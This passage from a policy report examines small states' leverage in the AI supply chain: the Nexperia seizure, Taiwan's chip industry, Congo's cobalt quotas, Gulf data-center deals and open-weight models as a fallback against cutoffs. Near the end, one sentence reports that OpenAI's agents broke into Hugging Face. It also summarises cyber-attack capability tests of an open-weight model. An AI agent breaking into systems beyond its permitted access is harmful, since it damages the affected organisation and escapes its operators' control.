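The Dutch government used its legal powers more boldly with Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia's simple chips cost a few cents each and have little to do with AI, but nearly every car contains them. On September 30, 2025, Economics Minister Vincent Karremans invoked a 1952 law that let him block or reverse the company's decisions, because he feared its management would move technology and production out of Europe. Within days an Amsterdam court suspended the Chinese chief executive. Court papers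 later showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that he would probably have to be replaced for Nexperia to escape American trade restrictions.

On October 4 China barred Nexperia's Chinese operation from exporting. Nexperia makes most of its silicon wafers in Europe, but a plant in China cuts and packages about 70% of the finished chips. Carmakers began to run short of chips, and Honda cut production in North America. China started to exempt civilian customers in November, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea. Karremans suspended his order on November 19.

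The Netherlands controlled the company's headquarters, but customers could not quickly replace a production step that China controlled. Many companies from small countries are vulnerable in this way because they do their cheapest work abroad. The Dutch also needed two larger powers to meet before chip shipments could resume.

### Taiwan's silicon shield

Taiwan, with 23 million people, makes about 92% of the world's most advanced chips. According to the "silicon shield" argument, this protects it from China. An invasion would probably stop the factories, which would hurt China's own industry and give the United States a strong reason to defend the island. The argument is hard to test because China also did not invade before TSMC, Taiwan's main chipmaker, existed.

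Taiwan has tried to use chips as leverage against a weaker country. In September 2025 it announced that exporters would need permission to sell 47 types of chip-related products to South Africa, which was pressing Taiwan to move its representative office out of Pretoria. South Africa asked for talks, and Taiwan suspended the measure two days later. Taiwan has not threatened similar restrictions against the United States, its main source of weapons.

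In Taiwan's case, the United States makes the demands. In January 2026 Washington agreed to cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%. In return, Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government would guarantee another $250 billion in credit. A chipmaker building an American factory could import two and a half times the factory's planned capacity free of chip tariffs during construction, and one and a half times afterwards.

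Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to move 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, and Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called that impossible. In February the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs the deal had lowered but left in place the president's separate power to tax chip imports.

Späth argues that every factory abroad weakens the shield a little, and expects Taiwan to keep its most advanced processes at home as long as the shield matters. The Arizona factories still rely on processes that TSMC develops in Taiwan, so they would fall behind if the island's laboratories closed. But once American factories can supply the military and the largest AI developers, the United States would lose much less in a blockade of Taiwan, even if the island still made most of the world's advanced chips.

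Relocation also makes the obsolescing bargain work against Taiwan. TSMC has committed $165 billion to Arizona, and it cannot move those factories if a later administration demands more. Taiwan gets lower tariffs now, which it may well need, but in return it gives up leverage it cannot easily rebuild.

### What smaller states hold

Several smaller countries have companies with comparable niches. VAT, a Swiss firm, makes most of the vacuum valves in chipmaking equipment. IMS Nanofabrication in Austria is a leading maker of the machines that draw the patterns for the most advanced chips. Mellanox, an Israeli company, makes most of the networking equipment that lets thousands of Nvidia chips work together. Singapore produces about a tenth of the world's chips.

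Few of these niches are under the sole control of a small state. Nvidia bought Mellanox in 2020, Intel owns most of IMS, and foreign companies own most of Singapore's chip factories. VAT is Swiss but has a large factory in Malaysia.

These positions did not help much when the US government last ranked countries by access to advanced AI chips. The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule put Austria, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland in the middle group, below New Zealand and Norway, which supply far less to the chip industry. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea were in the top group, so controlling a very large chokepoint may have helped. Among small states, a close alliance with the United States and a low risk of chip smuggling seem to have mattered more.

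Another problem is that VAT is far removed from the AI developers. It sells valves to equipment makers, who sell machines to TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia, which sells them to cloud firms, which rent them to developers. The Swiss government couldn't put pressure on a developer such as Anthropic without disrupting all the companies in between, including some of VAT's best customers. This weakens Chatham House's idea of trading a specialized capability for guaranteed access, at least for a niche this far up the chain, because the companies that buy the valves have no models to offer.

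### Cobalt from the Congo

A government has firmer control over a mineral deposit, because no buyer can move it abroad. The Democratic Republic of Congo, a large but economically weak country of more than 100 million people, mines over 70% of the world's cobalt, which goes mainly into batteries. In February 2025, with the price at about $21,000 a tonne after years of oversupply, its government stopped all cobalt exports. In October it replaced the ban with quotas of 18,125 tonnes for the rest of 2025 and 96,600 tonnes for each of the next two years, less than half of the roughly 220,000 tonnes the country produced in 2024.

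By the end of 2025 the cobalt price was above $50,000. At $50,000, a full year's quota is worth about $4.8 billion, compared with $4.6 billion for the whole of 2024's output at the February price. The state charges a 10% royalty, so it would collect about $480 million instead of $460 million, while more than half of the cobalt stayed in the country for later sale. The government did lose revenue in 2025, when exporters could ship nothing for nearly eight months.

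Congo could sustain its ban on cobalt exports because its cobalt is mostly a by-product of copper, its largest export, which the mines kept selling. A country of three million people with one mine and one main export could not have kept up such a ban for nearly as long.

The quotas gave Congo influence over the price, but not over the rest of the supply chain. Chinese refineries process 79% of the world's cobalt, according to Akimitsu, and most of the quota went to foreign mining companies. Indonesia is increasing its output, and many carmakers already use cobalt-free batteries. High cobalt prices encourage both. In December 2025 Congo also signed a partnership that offers American companies better access to its minerals, hoping for help against the rebels in its east, but the rebels captured the city of Uvira within a week.

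Akimitsu finds that mineral refining is more geographically concentrated than mineral deposits, so for most minerals processing capacity is what is scarce. Gallium, a metal used in some chips, is the extreme case. China produces 99% of it, but companies recover it as a by-product of turning bauxite into alumina, so Jamaica, which has alumina refineries, could in principle produce some. The market is small, though, and Chinese producers could cut their prices as soon as a new plant opened, so Jamaica would need a buyer willing to pay extra for a non-Chinese source.

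### Pax Silica

In December 2025, the United States launched Pax Silica, a group for countries with useful positions in the AI supply chain, to secure the supply of minerals, chips, computing and AI models among its partners. Singapore and Israel signed at the launch, Qatar followed in January, and the European Union joined in June after France initially objected. The group had 24 signatories by September 2026, including Japan, South Korea and the EU, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

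Members of Pax Silica sign a declaration that has no legal force. They promise to cooperate on supply chains and protect sensitive technology, which in practice means aligning with Washington against China. Washington may expect more. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that described signing as a commitment incompatible with membership in "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The likely target was a Chinese-led AI organization that Kazakhstan had joined after signing Pax Silica. But Brookings points out that the wording could also cover independent groups of middle powers unconnected to China. A small state therefore couldn't be sure whether buying compute jointly with its neighbors would conflict with its membership.

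The small members have received no published guarantee of chips or models in return. Singapore, Israel and Qatar signed but were still subject to the June cutoff, and Singapore was also subject to the November license requirement for advanced chips. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have benefited from American chip and data center deals, but they negotiated those separately and could offer capital and energy.

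Membership may still be worthwhile. Brookings thinks it can help countries withstand Chinese pressure, and a small state hears about American plans earlier as a member. Joining has few drawbacks as long as Washington doesn't enforce the kind of exclusivity in the draft letter.

### Pressure and substitutes

The best argument for specialization is that the niche is valuable even if the state never uses it as a threat. ASML brings the Netherlands jobs, taxes and money to invest. In 2025 it put €1.3 billion into France's Mistral. That investment may do more for Dutch access to AI than any threat to withhold lithography machines, since it helps finance a European alternative.

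Openly using the position to apply pressure is riskier. Brookings argues that Europe, Japan and South Korea should make American dependence on their supplies more visible, so that both sides have a reason for restraint, but should not use those supplies to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. This is sensible advice for a group that makes most of the chipmaking equipment produced outside the United States. It is less useful to a single small state, because Washington may not notice that state's contribution until it stops.

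Being an indispensable supplier also gives customers a reason to find a substitute, even when another state threatens to restrict sales. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to develop their own tools faster (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). China completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, partly with components from older ASML systems, according to a Reuters investigation cited by TrendForce (2025). The Chinese government wanted the machine to produce working chips by 2028, although people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Reuters has since reported that China has started making its own immersion DUV machines, the type it still buys from ASML.

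These machines may take years to match ASML's. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* found that Chinese companies made their much-publicized 7-nanometer chips with stockpiled ASML equipment and that Chinese lithography had made little real progress. But a substitute can reduce a dominant supplier's power without being as good as the original. As the earlier calculation of cost multipliers showed, the last few percent of market share are worth the most to such a supplier, and it loses them first.

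A government also cannot easily choose the next chokepoint. Chatham House acknowledges that nobody knows which companies will be the ASMLs and TSMCs of the 2030s. ASML spent roughly two decades and billions of euros on EUV lithography, with money from Intel, Samsung and TSMC, before chipmakers used it in volume. A country of three million could afford perhaps one investment of that size, and would probably need foreign partners, who would want some control.

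Chatham House therefore emphasizes protecting promising firms, and regrets that Britain let Google buy the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. Blocking such sales is difficult for a small state because its best companies usually need foreign capital and customers to grow, and founders may leave if they expect the government to block a sale. The state could instead allow a sale on the condition that research and production stay in the country. That would keep the jobs and skills, but the new owner's government would gain a say over exports.

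## Does hosting data centers give a small state leverage?

A country without a company like ASML may still have spare electricity, land and officials who can approve construction quickly, all of which AI companies need. In *The Compute Hierarchy*, an essay for an Abu Dhabi think tank, Ereli (2026) argues that hosting data centers "converts physical advantages into negotiating leverage" with the leading AI powers. Ereli also warns that a state that aligns with one power to secure chips becomes more dependent on it. So far, the Gulf states' experience supports this warning more than the claim about leverage.

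### Territory, operator and chips

A data center can stand in one country while a company from another runs it, using chips designed by a company from a third. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, treat location, operator and chip designer as separate levels of control, because each gives power over the machines to a different government.

The host government can tax the data center, inspect it, set conditions for its electricity supply and, as a last resort, seize it. The operator's home government can give orders to the company. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) explains that international law lets a state claim authority over its own companies wherever they work, and that both the United States and China can compel their companies to hand over data stored abroad. The chip designer's government can stop the sale of new chips,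 spare parts and support.

These powers can conflict. Suppose Washington ordered an American cloud firm to close the accounts of a ministry in a country that hosts one of the firm's data centers. The host could threaten to cut off the site's electricity, but staff in the United States could close the accounts first. Richardson and colleagues stress that a legal claim gives a government real control only if the government can enforce it and the company cooperates.

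Few countries have authority at more than one level. Hawkins and colleagues counted 225 cloud regions (clusters of linked data centers) of nine large providers and found AI chips in 132 of them, across 33 countries. Brazil was the only such country in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI chips run by a domestic operator. The count leaves out smaller national cloud firms, so it may miss a few countries.

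Richardson and colleagues compiled data through 2024 on 775 data center projects outside the United States. American companies ran 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the total value. Among projects meant for AI, the American share of the value was 56%. Domestic operators accounted for 11% of the total value. Another 36% had no identified operator, so the American share may be higher. Cloud and chip companies now sell "sovereign" products to governments worried about relying on American companies, but Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these products often change the form of that dependence.

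### What the United Arab Emirates offered

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has traded hosting data centers for access to AI technology on a larger scale than any other country. It has about 11 million people, just over the usual cutoff for a small state, and far more money than most countries of its size. Its leading AI company, G42, is one of the business interests of Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser and the president's brother.

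Washington wanted the UAE to give up its Chinese suppliers. Until about 2024, Chinese technology filled G42's data centers, according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). That year the Biden administration reportedly brokered a $1.5 billion Microsoft investment in G42 to keep China out. It then licensed chips for a Microsoft facility in the UAE on condition that Chinese users be kept out, according to GZERO Media's *Microsoft gets OK to send chips to the UAE*. In 2025 the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China. A year later its ambassador in Washington said, "We are not hedging, we are not diversifying."

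The UAE traded away its fallback, which a state can do only once. A small state whose telecom network uses Huawei equipment may be able to make a similar trade on a much smaller scale. The UAE kept a minor hedge through its state-backed investment firm MGX, which invested in a Paris data center whose main customer is Mistral.

The UAE also offered capital. MGX helped launch Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion plan for American data centers, and joined Microsoft and BlackRock in an infrastructure fund that could reach $100 billion, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*. Essaid (2026), in *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war*, puts total UAE commitments to American AI infrastructure at $1.4 trillion, more than two years of the country's economic output.

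In May 2025 the presidents of the United States and the UAE announced plans for a 5-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest outside the United States. G42 would build it and operate it with American partners, and it would run on nuclear, solar and gas power. The UAE could also build slightly faster than the United States. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that before the war with Iran, connecting a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months in the UAE and two years in the United States.

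Most of the capacity was not meant for Emiratis. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) says the compute is reserved for the largest American cloud firms and other approved providers, which can serve customers across the region.

### Chips promised, licensed and delivered

Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42. No chips were shipped for months, because earlier American rules still required a license for each sale. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 buy the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.S.-U.A.E. AI Collaboration Leaps Forward*. Those chips would use about 100 megawatts, a fiftieth of the campus's planned capacity. The department reportedly granted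 the license only after pressing the UAE to carry out its investment pledges.

A first shipment of advanced chips arrived in May 2026, a year after the announcement and six months after the license. By July only a "first batch" of unknown size had reached G42. Such delays reduce the chips' value, because AI chips stay only briefly at the leading edge. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) therefore recommended that Washington set a standard time between approval and delivery.

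On July 10 the Commerce Department dropped the license requirement for selected chip buyers in the UAE. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lists them as the country's government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Emirati state-owned companies are not included, so the national oil company would still need a license to buy its own chips. The rule sets no public limit on how many chips these buyers can purchase. Il Foglio puts the campus's eventual capacity at 2.5 million processors, about 70 times the number allowed under the November license.

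G42 and Core42 must become American companies or apply again by April 6, 2027, when G42's exemption expires. In September G42 was in early talks about selling a majority stake to an American company or setting up a new entity in the United States, according to Eastmoney's *阿布扎比G42据悉考虑引入美国控股股东 以确保获得先进AI芯片* (2026). If G42 sells, the UAE will keep authority over the land and electricity, but the operators will be American, as the chips already are.

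By late 2026, a G42 company had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and was preparing them for use, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Those 200 megawatts are 4% of the campus's planned capacity.

### Was it the hosting that won the exemption?

The July rule gives other reasons for favoring the UAE: its help against Iran, its role as a trading hub and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. Just Security suggests it may also have helped that Sheikh Tahnoon bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff.

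Singapore's case suggests that hosting data centers gave it little leverage. It has one of Asia's largest concentrations of data centers, yet the November rule tightened its access to advanced chips four months after Washington had eased the UAE's. Worries about diversion do not fully explain the difference, because American officials had also worried about the UAE's Chinese connections. The UAE could help in a war and had a great deal of money.

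Hosting data centers also did not protect Emirati users from the June cutoff of Fable 5, because owning a data center does not give a country access to a model that the developer has switched off.

Washington also influences whom the host can serve. Just Security objected that the July rule removed limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centers. Those limits had been conditions of the old licenses, and the November rule on remote access partly restored them. A host that sought better terms by offering its capacity to both the US and China would therefore risk its chip supply.

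### Data centers in wartime

Some Gulf officials may have hoped that American data centers would give the United States another reason to defend them, much as Taiwan's chip industry, its "silicon shield", is supposed to protect Taiwan. The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, made the data centers targets. In March Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In April Iran's armed forces published a video with a map of the Abu Dhabi campus, which is near an air base that hosts American troops. Iranian missiles hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again in July.

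The UAE now plans to spread the later phases over several sites. Officials are considering interceptors, electronic jamming and underground halls, and may put the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

Even without further damage, the war makes the Gulf a more expensive place to build. Just Security assumed a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and annual war insurance costing 0.5% of the investment. Under these assumptions, a data center in the UAE would earn less than one in the United States.

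Bahrain has about 1.6 million people and less than 800 square kilometers of land, so it cannot copy the UAE's dispersal plan. A small state that keeps its government's data in a single cloud region should have a copy in another country, even if it objects to foreign jurisdiction over that data. Countries far from any likely war, such as Uruguay or Iceland, may now find it easier to attract data centers.

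### Kenya and Armenia

Kenya has more than 50 million people but little economic weight. In May 2024 Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion package for the country, including a geothermal-powered data center at Olkaria in the Rift Valley. The data center would start at 100 megawatts and could grow to 1 gigawatt. The companies expected it to open within two years of signing final agreements, but it was not running two years after the announcement.

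The full data center campus in Kenya would need more electricity than all the country's geothermal plants can now produce, and about 60% of what the country generates in a year. Kenya would have authority over the site, but the builder would be Emirati and the cloud service and chips American. Either the Emirati or the American government could therefore stop the project, and the UAE has depended on American permission to buy chips.

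Armenia, with about three million people, is a closer match for the small states this report considers. In June 2025 Firebird, a start-up whose founders come from the Armenian diaspora, announced a $500 million AI data center there with support from Nvidia and the government. Washington approved the chips, and in February 2026 Firebird said it had permission to expand to 50,000 chips and a total investment of $4 billion, equal to about 15% of Armenia's annual output. Firebird planned to open the first phase in 2026, but as the UAE found, chips can arrive long after a license to buy them is granted.

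Armenia had neither unusually cheap power nor a wealth fund, but it had well-connected engineers abroad. The approvals also came while the United States was brokering peace between Armenia and Azerbaijan and wanted a larger role in the region. Other small states can cultivate their diasporas, as Taiwan did, but they cannot control whether the United States takes an interest in their region.

### What 100 megawatts brings in

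The first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi is to cost $30 billion, so as a rough estimate, 100 megawatts would cost $3 billion and hold about 35,000 chips. If each chip rents for $3 an hour and is always busy, the operator takes in about $920 million a year. Its profit after electricity and depreciation is about $410 million, assuming that electricity costs 7 cents a kilowatt-hour and that $2 billion of the investment is equipment that lasts five years and $1 billion is buildings and power connections that last twenty. The table shows what the host might use and gain each year.

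| Item | Assumption | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used | Full load all year | 876 gigawatt-hours |
| Water used | 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour | 1.6 million cubic meters |
| Wages | 150 permanent staff at $30,000 | $4.5 million |
| Profit tax | 15% of $410 million | $61 million |
| Electricity levy | 2 cents per kilowatt-hour | $17.5 million |
| A fifth of the chips for free | 7,000 chips at $3 an hour | $184 million |

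These figures overstate what the operator earns, because chips sit idle some of the time and large customers get discounts. Construction would employ many more people, but only for a year or two.

The electricity would be about a tenth of what Armenia generates. Selling spare power to a data center is good business, but a country without any has to build new plants or let prices rise for everyone else. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) identifies compute as the part of sovereign AI with the heaviest physical footprint. The water in the table would supply about 43,000 people at 100 liters a day each, though closed cooling systems use much less.

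A host country may never collect tax on a data center's profits, because the cloud firm can book them in another country, as drug companies in Colombia did, and governments often waive taxes to attract data centers. A levy on electricity is harder to avoid because the electricity is metered in the host country and, as with Jamaica's bauxite levy, the amount owed does not depend on declared profits.

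Reserved compute could be worth more than everything else in the table, but giving the state a fifth of the chips for free would take almost half of the operator's profit, and the operator would probably build elsewhere. A right to rent the same chips at the market price costs the operator much less and still guarantees supply in a shortage. Seven thousand chips would be a lot for a country of three million, since Switzerland's national supercomputer has about 10,000 older ones.

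A small state may not need to host much AI itself. Eric Leandri, who runs Aleria, an Emirati company that sells AI systems under national control, told Essaid that only about 30% of a state's work requires such systems. People can also use AI hosted elsewhere. By the end of 2025, before the campus had opened, 64% of working-age people in the UAE were using AI, one of the highest rates in the world.

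### Does the host's position improve after construction?

The obsolescing bargain favored countries with mines, but a data center operator can leave more easily. Under the assumptions above, an operator that had to abandon everything would lose $3 billion on opening day, $1.65 billion after three years and $750 million after five. If the host allowed it, the operator could instead move the chips, which would be in demand at other sites while chips are scarce.

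A host that seized the chips could run open-weight models on them for a few years, but it would have trouble maintaining them and attracting another operator. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, mostly from hardware faults. Many such faults need only a restart, but some need a replacement part, which the host could no longer buy. The host would also stop receiving software updates. American lawmakers have proposed requiring exported chips to report their location, though Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switch.

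After the data center opens, the host's best opportunity to bargain comes when the chips wear out and the operator must decide whether to spend another $2 billion at the site. The buildings and the grid connection still work, and starting again elsewhere could take about two years. If power connections are scarce around the world, the operator will make concessions to stay, and the host can ask for more reserved compute or a higher levy. If other countries have empty buildings with power, the host has to offer good terms again.

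This assumes that the operator paid for the site. In Abu Dhabi, G42 is building the data centers and much of the sunk money is Emirati, so an empty data center would cost the UAE more than its American tenants. The UAE has also invested in data centers in the United States, which American regulators control. This puts it in a position similar to TSMC's in Arizona. The demand that G42 become an American company takes effect in 2027, after the first buildings are finished. Refusing it then would leave the UAE with expensive buildings and an uncertain supply of chips.

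A country of three million will usually do better to let the foreign operator pay for the buildings and chips, and to spend its own money on power plants and grid lines that other users could take over. It should settle the levy and the reserved compute before granting the power connection. If the power contracts expire when the first chips need replacing, after about five years, the country can reopen the terms just as the operator is deciding whether to reinvest.

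## Can open-weight models and better contracts protect a small state from a cutoff?

Hosting data centers did not protect the UAE from the June 2026 cutoff. To keep AI services running through a cutoff, a state needs a stored copy of an open-weight model, chips within its borders to run it, and people who can move services to it. Better contracts can make the move easier, but few contract terms protect against a government order.

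### Keeping a copy at home

Suppose again that a tax office reads documents with a foreign frontier model. To prepare for a cutoff, its government first downloads an open-weight model and the software that runs it. Kimi K3, for example, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes and fit on one hard drive. The government should store the file itself instead of relying on a company that hosts the model abroad.

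The hardware costs much more than the storage. Moonshot recommends running K3 on linked groups of at least 64 chips. At the Abu Dhabi campus's expected cost of about $86,000 per chip, buildings included, one group would cost about $5.5 million. A small public buyer might pay more. France spent €25 million on a research computer with 112 AI chips, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects. At that price per chip, one group would cost about $15 million. A second group at another site would protect against breakdowns.

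Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestically run capacity for government and critical infrastructure costs from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language or a special field costs single-digit millions, and testing models and training staff costs tens of millions a year. These are rough orders of magnitude. In a country of three million people, $100 million of equipment would cost about $33 per person, and $20 million a year for staff would cost about $7 per person each year.

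The tax office's software must then be able to send documents to either model. Instructions written for one model may work badly with another, so staff need to test both models on the same documents and practice switching regularly. Domestic capacity will probably be too small for every office, so the government should decide in advance which services get it first.

A small state may find it harder to hire people to run an open-weight model than to pay for one. In a developer survey for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Developers complained most about infrastructure costs, security, maintenance and difficult deployment, and only 17% said that performance was not good enough. Small states have few specialists to deal with these problems. The operator also takes over safety work that a vendor would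 otherwise do, such as watching for misuse. Moonshot warns that its K3 model may make unexpected decisions when instructions are ambiguous.

### How far behind is the fallback?

In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested how well K3 could attack computer systems. Defenders need similar skills to find flaws in their own software. One of the two tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at such tasks. K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

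The second test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven.

The institutes ran the closed models without the safeguards that block dangerous requests, so ordinary customers would get less from those models than the scores suggest. K3's overall cyber rating is based on ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error. The simulated network was built with a way in, and it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The tests are therefore better evidence of the gap between models than of how K3 would do against a real organization.

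On general tasks, open models are three to four months behind closed ones, and the gap has not clearly widened since July. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months for the first part of 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a closed model first matched the score of the best open one. K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published it. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind on November 4, but the gap had grown to 93 days by December 3 because no open model had overtaken it. A stored model's lag grows in the same way, so a country that never replaced its copy of K3.1 Pro would be about 14 months behind by November 2027.

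Open-weight models lag further behind the frontier on cyber tasks. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the lag had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months by the summer of 2026. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported Epoch AI's estimate of 6–7 months. The two organizations used different tests, so the higher figure is weak evidence that the lag has grown again.

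Public benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) may make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones. A government should therefore compare models on its own documents, which no developer has seen.

A lag measured in months also doesn't show how much less capable open models are. Mozilla estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind on the length of task they could complete, while the length closed models could handle was doubling every 5.5 months. At that rate, closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). If the doubling time fell to three months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.8 times as long. The gap also varies by task. Open models match or lead closed ones at building websites, but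 in expert-graded professional work Anthropic's Fable 5 was 92 Elo points ahead of K3, which means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time.

This loss is tolerable for a lot of government work. Woodward and Rogoyski think defenders can sort security logs, review code and decide which repairs are urgent without a frontier model. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the same programming tasks as closed models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the company used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

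Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy for middle powers, disagrees that "good enough" will do. He argues that AI will make competition so close that firms with slightly worse systems lose business, and that governments need AI as good as their attackers'. His argument applies less to a tax office, which has no rivals and can work through a cutoff with an older model. A software exporter in the same country may permanently lose customers to foreign firms that still have the best model.

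### Is the insurance worth the price?

*AI and sovereignty* (Allas, 2026) treats domestic capability as insurance. Its value depends on how likely a cutoff is, how long it lasts and how much worse the substitute is. Suppose a country of three million people has a national income of $60 billion and would lose 1% of it, or $600 million, in a year without frontier AI. A fallback that costs $30 million a year and prevents half of that loss would pay for itself if year-long cutoffs happened more than once every ten years on average.

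By the same arithmetic, the saving in an 18-day cutoff, like the one in June 2026, would be about $15 million, half of one year's cost. The true saving would be somewhat larger, because the first days of a cutoff are the most disruptive. Even so, a small state would find it hard to justify spending $30 million a year only to get through short interruptions.

But Allas notes that some domestic capability is useful even if a cutoff never happens. The chips kept as a fallback can process confidential records every day, and staff learn by running them. A state that would otherwise rent capacity for confidential work should subtract that rent from the cost of the fallback.

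The cheaper option is to store the weights, build software that can switch to them, and arrange to rent chips if needed. This costs very little until a cutoff. But other customers would probably want the same chips then, and a foreign owner could refuse to rent them out. A sensible compromise is to own enough hardware for the few services that cannot stop and rent capacity for the rest.

### Chinese models and American rules

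The best open-weight models are Chinese. Mozilla reports that in August 2026, Chinese open-weight models were seven of the ten that handled the most text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models. China could stop publishing them. Woodward and Rogoyski think it might do so if, for example, attackers used Chinese models against Chinese interests. Leicht adds that the developers might lose interest in publishing them once foreign customers depend on free models.

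A halt would leave other countries with a fallback that becomes outdated. They could then turn to the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind the closed frontier on December 3, by Raschka's measure. Choosing Ergo over K3.1 Pro today means giving up about three months of progress. That is a small loss for most office work, and a government worried about Chinese software may prefer to accept it.

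The United States could make the Chinese models harder to use. In July 2026, 179 start-up founders and companies protested after reports that it was considering restrictions on the models. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a joint defense of open weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington. According to Mozilla, the government had decided against a ban by September. An American ban would not automatically apply to a ministry in Uruguay, but American cloud firms would have to stop hosting the models. Washington could also make avoiding Chinese models a condition of selling chips, as it made the UAE cut ties with Chinese suppliers.

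The start-up group's letter drew a useful distinction between a model that a Chinese company operates remotely, which a government might reasonably be wary of, and published weights run on domestic machines, over which the company has no continuing control. Small states can apply the same distinction when hedging between the United States and China. Buying AI services from both an American and a Chinese company sends data to both countries and may antagonize Washington. Running a Chinese model domestically, without a connection to its developer, provides much of the same protection against a cutoff with less of those risks. The model could still contain hidden flaws that a small team would struggle to find. The letter was also lobbying, and American officials are not obliged to accept its distinction.

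A small state that runs open-weight models on domestic hardware will probably still depend on American chips. Nvidia supplies chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index. An export ban would therefore weaken this fallback over the years.

### National models

Some small states have built their own models. The developers of Switzerland's Apertus estimated that training its larger version would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips. At $3 a chip-hour, that would cost about $27 million, not counting salaries and failed experiments. That version has 70 billion parameters, a fortieth as many as K3. When it was released in 2025, its developers found that it rivaled open-weight models of similar size on multilingual tests, but it was well behind the best models available. Swisscom, the country's largest telecom company, offers it to business customers.

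Singapore put S$70 million (about $52 million) into the national program behind SEA-LION, its model for Southeast Asian languages. The Indonesian technology company GoTo has based its own Indonesian-language model on SEA-LION. A small country's model can therefore find users in a neighboring market.

Training compute can cost less than this. SK Telecom, a South Korean company, trained a model of 519 billion parameters in about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 chips, according to CNAS. At the same $3 an hour per chip, that would cost $5–8 million. But South Korea is a middle power with many more AI engineers than a small state, and the company bought the chips itself.

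A national model is a poor use of money as protection against a cutoff. A state can download a much stronger model for free and adapt it for a few million dollars, and most governments with model projects do something similar. Of the 25 projects in the CNAS index that disclose which model they started from, 14 used Meta's Llama. Building a model may still be worthwhile for the sake of the national language or local skills. Leicht warns that governments tend to protect national models by making their own offices use them, which leaves those offices worse off every day to guard against a cutoff that may never happen. The temptation to do this could be greater in a small country, where the government may be the model's only large customer.

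### What "sovereign" products provide

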